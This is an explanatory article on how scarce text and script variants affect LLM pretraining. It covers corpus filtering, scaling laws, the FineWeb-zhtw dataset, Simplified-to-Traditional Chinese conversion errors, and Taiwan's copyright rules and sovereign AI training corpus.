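# Low-resource languages in large language model pretraining: scarce text, script variants and unequal model quality

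## How training text gives a model its languages

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by training on a corpus, a collection of text, often trillions of words long, assembled by its developers. The developers do not give it a grammar or a dictionary. Its ability in a language such as Norwegian or Chichewa comes partly from documents in that language and partly from documents in other languages, through an effect called cross-lingual transfer.

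The world has more than 7,000 languages, and most of them have very little text online. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or few annotated datasets, however many people speak it. The label can also fit one written form of a widely spoken language. Chinese text is abundant, but far more of it uses Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China and Singapore, than Traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Developers decide which documents enter a training corpus and in what proportions, and these decisions affect how well the model serves each group of speakers.

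### Predicting the next token

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It begins with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, have random values. The network receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit it reads: a word, part of a word, a character or part of a character. The training program compares this forecast with the token that did come next, shifts the parameters so that the right token would have scored higher, and goes on to the next position. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, write the quantity to maximise as

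L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of preceding tokens the network can see, and Θ stands for the parameters. Developers usually reverse the sign, average over tokens and call the result the loss, so that lower is better.

Pretraining needs no human labels, because the words the model must predict are already in the text. Ordinary web pages can therefore serve as training material, but a shortage of ordinary text in a language directly limits how well the model learns it.

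Before training starts, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens. One common method, byte pair encoding, merges the character sequences that occur most often in a sample of text and leaves rare strings in pieces (Pranav A and Augenstein, 2020, *2kenize*). If the sample is mostly English, the tokenizer keeps common English words whole but splits Chichewa words into fragments. The usual measure of this splitting is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. A ten-word sentence that becomes 13 tokens has a fertility of 1.3. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, compared tokenizers by measuring their fertility on Wikipedia text in nine languages. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so its fertility also depends on the program that decides where words end.

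A network processes a fixed number of tokens at a time, so it can process less text at once in a language with high fertility (many tokens per word). Each message in such a language also takes more computation. High fertility makes corpus sizes hard to compare too, since a billion tokens of Chichewa may contain much less writing than a billion tokens of English.

### From a web snapshot to a corpus

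Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation releases in snapshots. Each snapshot contains the raw code of billions of pages in many languages, including menus, spam and duplicates, so it needs extensive cleaning before it can serve as a corpus. Penedo and colleagues document a typical cleaning pipeline, the one used to build the English corpus FineWeb and its multilingual successor FineWeb2.

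Processing starts with software that drops web addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, then extracts the running text from the code of each remaining page.

A small classifier then uses short character sequences to identify each document's language, and gives the label a confidence score. Developers keep documents that score above a threshold, which may vary by language. For FineWeb, they kept documents that scored at least 0.65 for English, about 40 per cent of the total, and the other 60 per cent became the source material for all other languages. Commonly used classifiers cover between 107 and about 1,900 languages. Pages in a language without a label are discarded or put in another language's corpus.

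Even when a classifier has a label for a small language, pages it mislabels from larger languages can outnumber the real ones. If it mistakes one English page in 10,000 for Scots, a billion English pages yield 100,000 false Scots pages, which may well be more than the number of real ones. Penedo and colleagues report that where a small language has a large close relative, pages in the relative sometimes make up more than 90 per cent of the small language's corpus.

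Quality filters then remove documents that contain too much repetition, have an odd average word length, have too few lines ending in punctuation, or include none of the language's most common words. Developers first tuned these rules on English, and the thresholds work poorly for other languages. For example, Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones, and German words have more. Toxicity filters can similarly discard legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English, according to van Duijn and colleagues.

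Deduplication removes repeated or nearly identical documents, which waste training effort and encourage the model to memorise. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, FineWeb's developers used MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes fingerprint values from them. Their settings give every document 14 groups of eight values, and two documents count as duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one group. If s is the share of the two documents' distinct sequences that occurs in both, the probability of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. This is about 92 per cent for s = 0.8 and 5 per cent for s = 0.5, so the method catches most light rewrites and rarely matches documents with moderate overlap. The software keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates.

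The last step is choosing the corpus mix, the share of text that comes from each kind of source. Most of the text comes from web pages, and developers add books, news, encyclopaedias and computer code, usually giving edited sources more weight than their size alone would give them. The mix can matter more than the amount of text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe CLIMB, a framework from the chip maker NVIDIA that searches for the mixture giving the lowest loss in a small stand-in model. A model with under a billion parameters, trained on the resulting 400 billion tokens, beat comparable models trained on far larger unfiltered corpora. That search had plenty of text to choose from, but when a language's whole corpus is small, any text a filter removes is hard to replace.

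### How much text is enough

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the company DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 models. It goes by the name of one of them, Chinchilla. In van Duijn and colleagues' account it reads

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E ≈ 1.69 the loss that no amount of training removes. The second term is the penalty for a small model and the third the penalty for too little text, with B ≈ 410.7 and β ≈ 0.28. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against text. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens,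 fewer than two per parameter.

The third term estimates how much limited training text adds to the loss. With Hoffmann's values, it is about 0.18 at a trillion tokens and 1.24 at a billion, and halving it takes roughly twelve times as much text. These values come from mostly English text, so for other languages they show little more than the shape of the curve.

Developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 rule in practice. It minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Small models take less compute to run, so developers train them far past the ratio. Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024), for example, saw about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) give a newer reason in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. Developers now often let a model attempt a problem many times,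 and a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. From 106 trained models, they forecast that the best choice under a fixed compute budget is a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The heavily trained models they then built did outperform Chinchilla-style ones. All of their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the exact ratios may not carry over to large systems, but the direction matches what developers already do.

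This change has made training harder for languages with little text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 160 billion tokens; at Llama 3's ratio, it needs 15 trillion. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but only two of the four existing multilingual corpora that Penedo and colleagues used for comparison had enough Hindi for a run of 30 billion tokens without excessive repetition. The Chinchilla formula holds for tokens that the model sees once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual correction for repeated text, which replaces D with a smaller count of "effective" data because each further pass helps less.

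Pretraining a large model from scratch on one language alone is not feasible for most languages. Developers can instead include the language in a multilingual corpus or use continual pretraining, which means resuming an existing model's next-token training on new text, usually in one language. Finetuning, by contrast, is a short further training on a small set of examples of a task, such as questions with their answers. In continual pretraining, the model's parameters already encode English, much world knowledge and perhaps a related language, so it has less to learn from the new text. But unless developers extend the vocabulary, the model keeps its old tokenizer, which may split words in the new language into many tokens. Long training on the new text can also weaken the model's abilities in the old languages.

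### Speakers, text and edited text

The best-known attempt to rank languages by their resources is a six-class scale in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared about 2,485 languages by the number of annotated datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, and by the number of Wikipedia pages, which stood in for raw text.

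| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Greenlandic |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Cebuano |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

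The number of speakers explains little of this. Bhojpuri, with some fifty million speakers in India and Nepal, is in class 1 along with Greenlandic, which has fewer than sixty thousand. Joshi and colleagues opened their paper with two unnamed national languages, which the slides of their talk, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity in the NLP world* (2020), identify as Dutch and Somali. Dutch had 29 million speakers and Somali 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles to Somali's 5,500, and 69 catalogued datasets to Somali's two.

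Digital text also needs to be distinguished from curated text, which somebody has selected or edited, such as books, newspapers, encyclopaedias and official documents. The scale does this poorly. A language can have active forums but few digitised books, or a substantial newspaper archive that no web crawler can reach, and a count of its Wikipedia pages shows neither. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is probably in class 3 because a computer program generated most of its Wikipedia. The scale also has only one entry for Chinese, in the top class, so it does not show that Chinese is short of text in one of its two scripts.

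In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned an atlas of 192 grammatical features in 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions, such as whether adjectives precede nouns. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of corpora predicted a model's accuracy better than the language's geography, family or social situation. The best model, GPT-4o, scored only 0.367, and no model beat always choosing the most common answer. These questions test knowledge about a language rather than skill in using it. For skill, Arčon and colleagues cite Jaap Jumelet and colleagues (2025), who tested 42 models on grammatical agreement in 101 languages and found that accuracy rose strongly with a language's frequency in Common Crawl.

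Such gaps tend to perpetuate themselves. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes a cycle in which more online text produces a better model, and the better model attracts users and research money that lead to further development. Bengali, one of the most widely spoken languages in the world, is in the middle of the scale. Researchers have built Bengali tools for translation and sentiment analysis, but the language remains poorly served in programming and education.

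### Two scripts for one language

Scripts complicate the count because they do not match languages one to one. Arabic speakers use Arabic letters in print and often Latin letters in chat messages, and many Hindi speakers similarly switch between Devanagari and Latin letters. Penedo and colleagues therefore label every corpus with a language code and a script code, so that *arb_Arab* is Standard Arabic in Arabic script and *arb_Latn* is the same language in Latin letters. Different languages can also share a script. Norwegian, Chichewa and Māori all use Latin letters, and Mandarin and Cantonese both use Chinese characters.

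The government of the People's Republic of China began simplifying characters in the 1950s, and the 1986 edition of its official list has 2,244 simplified forms. Taiwan, Hong Kong and most overseas communities kept the older, Traditional characters. Simplified text is much more plentiful, so a developer who needs Traditional text may use software to convert it. This process, called script conversion, rewrites text from one script to another by rule or dictionary, and it introduces several kinds of error. *The Pitfalls and Complexities of Chinese to Chinese Conversion* (Halpern and Kerman, 1999) describes most of them.

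The simplest converters from Simplified to Traditional Chinese replace one character at a time. This causes errors because the simplification reform merged some characters. Simplified 发, for example, stands for both 發, "emit", and 髮, "hair". A converter that always picks 發 turns 头发, "hair", into the meaningless 頭發, while one that always picks 髮 gets 出发, "depart", wrong. Similarly, 后 covers both 後, "after", and 后, "queen", and 干 has at least four Traditional counterparts. About 12 per cent of Simplified characters have more than one Traditional counterpart.

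Converting whole words solves most such cases, provided the software correctly splits the unspaced text into words. A and Augenstein give the example 维护发展中国家共同利益, "safeguarding the common interests of developing countries". Split correctly, it contains 发展, "develop". Split one character too early, it contains 护发, "haircare", and the converter uses the character for hair in "developing". On 12,000 sentences from Hong Kong and Taiwanese literature and news, the simplest converter they tried got every character right in 56 per cent of sentences. OpenCC (*Open Chinese Convert*), a popular free converter, did so in 85 per cent, and their own system in 92 per cent. This measure is strict because one wrong character fails the whole sentence. OpenCC made only about four errors per thousand ambiguous characters, but in a corpus of billions of sentences, even that rate leaves a great many misspellings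 for a model to learn.

Mainland China and Taiwan use different words for many modern things, so converting every character correctly can still produce the wrong word. A computer mouse is 鼠标 on the mainland. Converting this word character by character gives 鼠標, but people in Taiwan say 滑鼠. Software is 软件 on the mainland and 軟體 in Taiwan, and information is 信息 and 資訊 respectively. OpenCC has a separate setting that also applies a dictionary of Taiwanese phrases. In an example from its documentation, 数据库 ("database") first becomes 數據庫, and the second stage changes that to Taiwan's 資料庫. An equivalent setting for Hong Kong phrases is still under development.

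Dictionaries have limits too. Mainland 文件 can mean a document, which is also 文件 in Taiwan, or a computer file, which is 檔案 there. A converter can only tell which is meant from context, and in 1999 Halpern and Kerman knew of none that could do so. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) counted 110 regional terms in several corpora and found that the mainland variants were significantly more frequent than the Taiwanese ones in every Simplified corpus. If only the characters of Simplified text were converted, a model pretrained on it would learn to write mainland Chinese in Traditional characters. Even if the vocabulary were converted correctly, the documents would still be about mainland schools, laws and companies.

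## FineWeb-zhtw: how much Traditional Chinese the web yields

Researchers can collect pages originally written in Traditional characters instead of converting Simplified text. In November 2024, MediaTek Research, the research arm of a Taiwanese chip designer, and Taiwan's National Applied Research Laboratories published a pipeline for doing this and the dataset it produces. *FineWeb-zhtw* (Lin, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) adapts the rules of the English FineWeb pipeline to Traditional Chinese. "Zhtw" is the usual code for Chinese as written in Taiwan.

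### From raw pages to Taiwanese text

Extracting text from a web page takes far more computation than discarding the page, so the pipeline begins with a quick test. The pre-filter drops any page without five consecutive characters from certain ranges of Unicode, the international standard that assigns each character a number. These ranges cover the two Japanese syllabaries and the main block of Chinese characters, which includes both Simplified and Traditional. Simplified Chinese and Japanese pages therefore pass, as does an English page that quotes a five-character Chinese phrase. The test removes only pages that cannot contain a passage of Traditional Chinese. A blocklist of spam sites then removes more pages, and an extractor pulls out the running text, with settings that exclude headers and footers but also lose some real text.

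The next step must separate Traditional from Simplified Chinese. fastText, a widely used classifier, gives both the same label, and Lin and colleagues found no tool that distinguished them accurately enough for whole documents. They kept fastText and added their own filter, which discards any document containing a character or phrase from a list. The remaining text is very likely to be Traditional Chinese, but the filter can also remove genuine Traditional text, such as a Taiwanese news story that quotes one listed phrase. Lin and colleagues do not report how much genuine text the filter removes. A looser filter would keep more text, so every figure below depends on how strict this one is.

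The text then goes through three sets of quality rules named after earlier English-language projects: Gopher, a DeepMind model; C4, a Google web corpus; and FineWeb itself. Lin and colleagues chose the rules' limits by trying many combinations of values and inspecting what each one kept and removed.

| Rules | What they remove |
|---|---|
| Gopher | Documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, more than one symbol per ten words, more than 30% of lines ending in an ellipsis, or none of the common function words |
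| C4 | Lines that contain "javascript", curly brackets or phrases such as "privacy policy"; documents in which brackets exceed 1% of the text |
| FineWeb | Documents with a line punctuation ratio below 0.04, more than 80% of lines shorter than ten characters, a character duplication ratio above 0.3, or a new line ratio above 0.3 |

Ten characters make about two words in English but can make a complete sentence in Chinese, so the English limit on short lines doesn't work and the cut-off has to be low. Chinese is written without spaces, so whether a text meets the 50-word minimum depends on how a program splits it into words. The ellipsis rule targets teaser pages that break off halfway through an article, because a model trained on them would learn to break off too.

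MinHash then removes near-identical documents. A last pass deletes the first or last line of a document if that line occurs more than 100 times in the snapshot, then repeats the check on the new first or last line. This removes slogans and notices that a site prints on every page.

### What one snapshot yields

About 0.5 per cent of the crawl remains after filtering. For the June 2024 snapshot, CC-MAIN-2024-26, that is 14.04 GB of plain text. Most of the loss occurs because most web pages are in other languages, not because of poor quality. Lin and colleagues counted documents up to the language identification stage and bytes after it, because the later rules delete single lines as well as whole documents, so the percentage is not strictly a share of pages.

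FineWeb-zhtw reports around 40 times as much English as Traditional Chinese at language identification, before any quality rules are applied. The two results fit together reasonably well. English made up about 40 per cent of the documents in FineWeb's source crawls, so a 40-fold gap puts Traditional Chinese at roughly 1 per cent. Quality rules and deduplication would then need to remove about half of that.

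*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a second corpus, HPLT v2, that allows a check on the gap. It covers 193 language varieties and combines Common Crawl with the Internet Archive, a separate non-profit web archive. Its classifier labels the two Chinese scripts separately. The corpus has 157 million Traditional Chinese documents with 287 billion characters, against 4.4 billion English documents with 17.1 trillion characters. That is 28 times as many documents in English and 60 times as many characters, but only about 20 times as many bytes, because the standard encoding, UTF-8, uses three bytes for a Chinese character and one for an English letter. The character count exaggerates the gap, since a Chinese character carries much more meaning than a letter, but no single unit is clearly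 the right one. All three ratios are in the tens, as is the one from Lin and colleagues. The corpus also has about eight times as much Simplified Chinese as Traditional, with 2.35 trillion characters.

### Scores from GPT-3.5

To test whether the filters improved the text, Lin and colleagues drew 1,000 random documents from each of three stages and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, give each document up to five points on each of three criteria. The table shows the average scores. The row for sensitive content is the total minus the other two rows.

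| Criterion | After basic filtering | After language identification | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese and naturalness (0–5) | 1.72 | 2.19 | 2.42 |
| Educational value (0–5) | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.04 |
| Absence of sensitive content (0–5) | 4.27 | 4.64 | 4.71 |
| Total (0–15) | 7.53 | 8.60 | 9.17 |

Statistical tests found that the differences between the three totals were very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear what the scores measure. About half of the final total comes from the sensitive-content criterion, on which the barely filtered text already did well. One of that criterion's five points requires a document to avoid topics such as politics and religion, so a sound report on an election can lose a point. The top point for educational value goes to text that suits primary or junior secondary school and has no complex content, which rules out most research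 articles. On naturalness, even the final dataset earns less than half the available points. Either much of the text is still poor or GPT-3.5 scored Traditional Chinese harshly, and Lin and colleagues collected no human ratings that could show which.

Higher scores from GPT-3.5 would not show that a model trained on the data is better. GPT-3.5 judged documents one at a time, but a model learns from the whole collection, so variety and size matter as well as average quality. A stricter filter can nearly always raise the average by keeping less text, but in a small corpus the lost text matters more than the higher average. The direct test is to train identical models on different versions of the text and compare them on the same benchmarks. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine European languages, training models of 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from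 each of four web corpora. Each model took about 3,000 GPU hours to train. Lin and colleagues trained no models, so their evidence is limited to the text itself.

### The 70-billion-parameter calculation

Lin and colleagues also claim that running their filters on all of Common Crawl would not yield enough text to train a 70-billion-parameter model on Traditional Chinese. They do not show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed with the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, under which a model of that size needs 1.4 trillion tokens.

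- **Needed:** 70 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 1.4 trillion tokens.
- **One snapshot:** 14.04 billion bytes ÷ 3 bytes per character ≈ 4.7 billion characters.
- **All of Common Crawl:** 4.7 billion characters × about 100 snapshots ≈ 470 billion characters.

At one token per character, 470 billion characters provide a third of the tokens the rule requires. The claim holds on these numbers, but each step of the calculation depends on an assumption.

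The three bytes are nearly exact. Digits and Latin letters take one byte each, so the true character count is slightly higher.

One token per character is a rougher guess. A tokenizer with many whole Chinese words in its vocabulary needs fewer, and one trained on little Chinese may need two or three. *Characterizing Bias* also found that most models use a substantially different number of tokens for the same name in Simplified and in Traditional characters. At the extreme, a tokenizer that treated every byte as a token would turn 100 snapshots into 1.404 trillion tokens, almost exactly the target. This would satisfy the rule without giving the model anything more to learn from.

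The calculation also assumes that one snapshot from 2024 is typical of all hundred and that the snapshots have no pages in common. The second assumption is false, because the crawler returns to many of the same sites. This assumption inflates the estimated supply more than any other.

The calculation also assumes 20 training tokens per parameter. At the ratio used for Llama 3 8B, 470 billion tokens would be enough for a model of only about 250 million parameters, though repeated passes over the text would allow a somewhat larger one. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the model trains only on Traditional Chinese web pages, which is unnecessary because of cross-lingual transfer from English and Simplified Chinese. The claim is best read as a measure of how little text there is, and it leaves open how good a model for Taiwan could be.

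### Later corpora

Larger datasets published since 2024 give real counts in place of the hundred separate snapshots. Hugging Face's *Fineweb-zhtw*, an undated dataset on that company's sharing site, starts from FineWeb2 and applies changes from MediaTek's version. It has 48 million documents and, by its developer's estimate, 72 billion tokens. The files take up 161 GB uncompressed, including metadata, which is enough for at most 54 billion Chinese characters, so the estimate implies a tokenizer that splits many characters into pieces. The rebuilt dataset is only about 11 times the size of the 2024 snapshot's yield, although FineWeb2 covers 96 snapshots according to *Toward Traditional Chinese ModernBERT* (Chen, He and Chen, 2025). Overlap between snapshots explains some of the difference, and stricter filtering may explain the rest.

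FineWeb2 has no separate total for Traditional Chinese because it puts all Mandarin under one label, where Penedo and colleagues count 636 million documents and 2.42 TB of text. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that in a random sample of 740,000 of these documents, 85 per cent were in Simplified characters and 15 per cent in Traditional. Even among documents that mention Taiwan, Simplified outnumbered Traditional two to one. Scaled up to all the Mandarin documents, the sample implies about 98 million in Traditional characters. If these are as long on average as the Simplified ones, they contain some 124 billion characters.

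HPLT v2 has more than twice as much Traditional Chinese, at 287 billion characters, but its developers removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that several crawls captured can appear several times. Oepen and colleagues report that on average 52 per cent of the text segments in HPLT v2 were unique. Their new version removes duplicates across all crawls for most languages and raises the average to 73 per cent, but Chinese is one of three exceptions because the process would take too much computation. If Traditional Chinese text is duplicated at the average rate, HPLT v2 has about 150 billion unique characters of it, not far from the FineWeb2 estimate.

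Smaller datasets have come from work on particular models. Chen and colleagues selected some 40 million FineWeb2 documents with a high share of Traditional text and added Chinese Wikipedia, for a total of 35.7 billion tokens. They used a tokenizer in which a developer had replaced Simplified entries with Traditional ones. *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B on a Single Consumer GPU* (2025) relies mainly on Taiwan-Text-Excellence-2B, which contains about 2 billion tokens of news and articles.

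The last column of the table applies the 20-to-1 rule to each corpus, counting one token per character where the source gives characters.

| Corpus | Traditional Chinese text | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-zhtw, one snapshot (Lin and colleagues) | 4.7 billion characters | 0.2 billion |
| The same yield from 100 snapshots, no overlap | 470 billion characters | 23 billion |
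| HPLT v2 (Burchell and colleagues) | 287 billion characters, with repeats | 14 billion |
| FineWeb2, estimated Traditional share | 124 billion characters | 6 billion |
| FineWeb-zhtw rebuilt from FineWeb2 (Hugging Face) | 72 billion tokens | 3.6 billion |
| ModernBERT corpus (Chen and colleagues) | 35.7 billion tokens, mostly Traditional | 1.8 billion |
| Taiwan-Text-Excellence-2B | 2 billion tokens | 0.1 billion |

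Lin and colleagues were right about the 70-billion-parameter model, and the shortfall is larger than their own yield suggests. The rebuilt dataset supplies 5 per cent of the 1.4 trillion tokens, and is too small even for the 100-billion-token comparisons that Oepen and colleagues ran for Norwegian and Finnish, unless the model sees some of the text twice. General Chinese corpora are much larger. ChineseWebText, a cleaned extract from Common Crawl, has 1.42 TB of text according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), nearly nine times as much as the rebuilt dataset. *DCAD-2000* (2025) lists 714 million Chinese documents, again under a single script label.

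Newer snapshots will add text, though not in proportion to their size. The January 2026 snapshot has 2.30 billion pages, according to Purdue University's research computing centre (Purdue RCAC, 2026), but earlier snapshots will already hold many of them. The most thorough recent collection comes from Hong Kong. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, processed every Common Crawl snapshot from 2013 to September 2025 and released the Traditional Chinese documents from each one. They found that, after a keyword filter, 49.1 per cent of the written Chinese documents from eight 2025 snapshots centred on Taiwan and 14.8 per cent on Hong Kong. The filter makes these shares unreliable as estimates for the whole web, but they suggest that counting Traditional characters overstates the supply of text about either place.

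Lin and colleagues concluded that Traditional Chinese needs public text from outside Common Crawl. Some of that text is also on the web, and for Chinese as a whole, HPLT v2 got more text from the Internet Archive than from Common Crawl. The rest of the text outside Common Crawl is largely in books and official documents, where copyright law determines what a developer may use.

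## Taiwan's public corpus: copyright, official documents and borrowed text

Taiwan's newspapers, novels, textbooks and government reports are almost all in Traditional characters, but model developers can use little of this text. Copyright covers most of the books and news, and much everyday writing is in private groups that web crawlers cannot enter. To make up for the shortage, Taiwanese developers have tried borrowing text from mainland China and collecting government documents.

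### What copyright law allows

A developer has to copy a book before training on it. Taiwan's Copyright Act gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their works, including in temporary copies. In June 2023 the Intellectual Property Office, which administers the Act, wrote in an official letter that training an AI model on large numbers of works involves reproduction and requires the rights holders' permission. The copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin (章忠信, 2026) takes the same view in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, an article on AI law and intellectual property.

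Two kinds of exception could make permission unnecessary. Articles 44 to 63 of the Act list specific uses that do not infringe, but they do not include data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Article 65 allows fair use in general. A court decides each case by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market, so a developer can be sure only after a lawsuit. Infringement can also bring criminal penalties. Li and Li (2026), in *文化創意永續與技術發展並進*, published in the Intellectual Property Office's journal, argue that this uncertainty favours large companies, which can pay for lawyers and licences. Universities and small firms use whatever text is easiest to get.

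Other jurisdictions have written clearer rules. Since 2018 Japan has allowed copying for information analysis, including by companies, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the work itself. The European Union allows anyone to mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner opts out, and owners cannot opt out of scientific mining by research organisations.

Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since 14 January 2026, has not settled the matter. Article 11 requires the government to provide "fair use", support and subsidies for AI development and training, and gives priority to new technology where regulations conflict. Chang objects that the government cannot provide fair use, because only the legislature can write an exception and only a court can apply Article 65 of the Copyright Act. Chang also argues that a basic act does not override a specialised statute such as the Copyright Act. Ministries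 have until January 2028 to bring their rules into line with the Basic Act, so an exception may still come. For now, a developer who wants to train on Taiwanese books or news has to get permission or risk a lawsuit.

Legal scholars disagree about how the law should change. Li and Li want a statutory exception for data mining, arguing that training measures statistical patterns in a text and nobody reads the copy for pleasure. Developers would have to disclose their sources, pay for commercial use, let authors opt out, and block outputs that infringe. A later article, *AI模型訓練之授權利用著作討論* (Chang, 2026), rejects the idea that a new kind of use should be free. Piano rolls, radio and the internet all brought new uses of existing works, and in each case legislators eventually gave authors a share of the income. If developers find a way to train without copying, Chang would create a separate right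 over AI training.

Courts abroad have not resolved the disagreement. Two American rulings in 2025 leaned towards fair use, while a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics. Article 65 takes its four factors largely from American law, so the American rulings may influence courts in Taiwan. Norway has made its books and newspapers available for an experiment through an agreement with rights holders.

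Older books are free to use, since copyright generally ends 50 years after the author's death, but they are a poor substitute for current writing. Li and Li point out that much of the openly available historical text in Traditional characters dates from before Taiwan's democratisation, when the government censored publications.

### Few writers and closed conversations

Even with a generous copyright exception, the number of people writing in Traditional characters would limit the supply of text. Li and Li cite research by Tzu-Wei Hung and colleagues that puts these writers at 2 per cent of the world's 1.45 billion Chinese speakers, or about 29 million people. According to the same research, mainland China has 96 per cent of the Chinese-language publishing market.

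Informal writing is also hard to collect. Messaging apps and private groups are closed to crawlers. Public forums are easier to reach, but much of the text on PTT and Dcard is gibberish, short-lived slang and flame wars, according to Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy (Ou and Chin, 2023, *China data slowing Taiwan's AI efforts*). Developers would have to clean it heavily. The corpus is therefore short of the kind of language people use with a chatbot, which is closer to a forum post than to a newspaper report.

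### The chatbot that named Xi Jinping

In October 2023 a research group at Academia Sinica put a trial chatbot online. The group had built the chatbot, CKIP-Llama-2-7b, on Meta's open model Llama 2 and named it after the academy's Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing lab as well as the Meta model. When users asked who "our country's leader" was, it named Xi Jinping, the president of China. It gave the national day as 1 October, the mainland's date, instead of Taiwan's 10 October, and the national anthem as the mainland's "March of the Volunteers". Academia Sinica took the chatbot offline.

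In a statement on 9 October, the academy listed its main training data as Wikipedia text in Traditional characters, abstracts of Taiwanese theses, and the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist (COIG), a collection of sample tasks with answers, according to *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023). Global Voices, a citizen-media site, reported that the researcher had taken COIG and a second collection, dolly-15k, from mainland sources and converted both from Simplified characters.

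The academy itself named COIG, but the report of its statement does not mention conversion. That claim comes from Global Voices, which also wrongly calls dolly-15k a mainland dataset. Lecture slides from National Taiwan University identify it as the work of Databricks, an American company. If the group did convert dolly-15k from Simplified characters, it must have used a Chinese translation.

Conversion of mainland text to Traditional characters would explain the answers well. In a mainland text, 我国 ("our country") means the People's Republic. Converted to 我國, the phrase is correct Traditional Chinese but still means the People's Republic. A model finetuned on such text would learn to give mainland answers in Taiwanese-style writing.

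Lee gave Ou and Chin another explanation, that the error came from mainland web content the chatbot had absorbed through Llama 2. Both explanations could be true, because Llama 2 could have supplied the mainland facts and COIG could have led the chatbot to answer from a mainland point of view. The group would have had to finetune the same model with and without the converted data to separate the two effects, and neither account includes that comparison.

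Eric Huang, chairman of the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, told Ou and Chin that developers can either convert mainland text or leave it out. Leaving it out may give the model too little text, which makes it less versatile and more likely to invent answers.

### A corpus of official documents

The government's language model, TAIDE, relied on local government documents, newspapers, research papers and university material. Collecting this text was slow. The Control Yuan, the state's audit and oversight body, found that TAIDE's developers had obtained 58 datasets from the public sector by approaching each office separately. Only two of the 58, a glossary of financial terms and a list of sights in Tainan, were complete on the government's open-data platform. Most of the platform's content was statistics and lists, which do little to teach a model to write.

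Copyright also restricts the use of public documents. In *「主權AI」合法利用著作之精進可能*, an article on lawful data for national AI models, Chang (2025) notes that Taiwan's freedom of information law lets people read a government document but doesn't give them permission to copy it for other purposes.

In late 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus to address both problems. More than 200 agencies had contributed by the launch, according to the ministry's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* The Ministry of Culture gave descriptions of public art and heritage sites, and the Ministry of Education gave dictionaries of Mandarin, Taiwanese and Hakka. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' slides for local governments, *建構「臺灣主權 AI 訓練語料庫」地方政府語料徵集研商會議* (2026), text must be in Traditional Chinese, written and checked by people, and made up of coherent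 passages instead of figures or bullet points. It should also reflect Taiwanese culture and perspectives. Suitable documents include policy papers, commissioned research, yearbooks, local histories, travel guides and teaching materials.

Contributing agencies first check who owns the rights. Copyright does not cover laws, official documents, press releases by officials or public examination questions, so an agency can release these immediately. Whether it can release a report by an outside contractor depends on the contract, and any third-party material in the report needs a separate licence. The agency then chooses between two licences. The Open Government Data License allows any use, including commercial use. The other, which the ministry wrote for the corpus, permits only AI training. It requires developers to credit the source, label their models' output as AI-generated, and avoid results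 that closely resemble the original text or damage its market.

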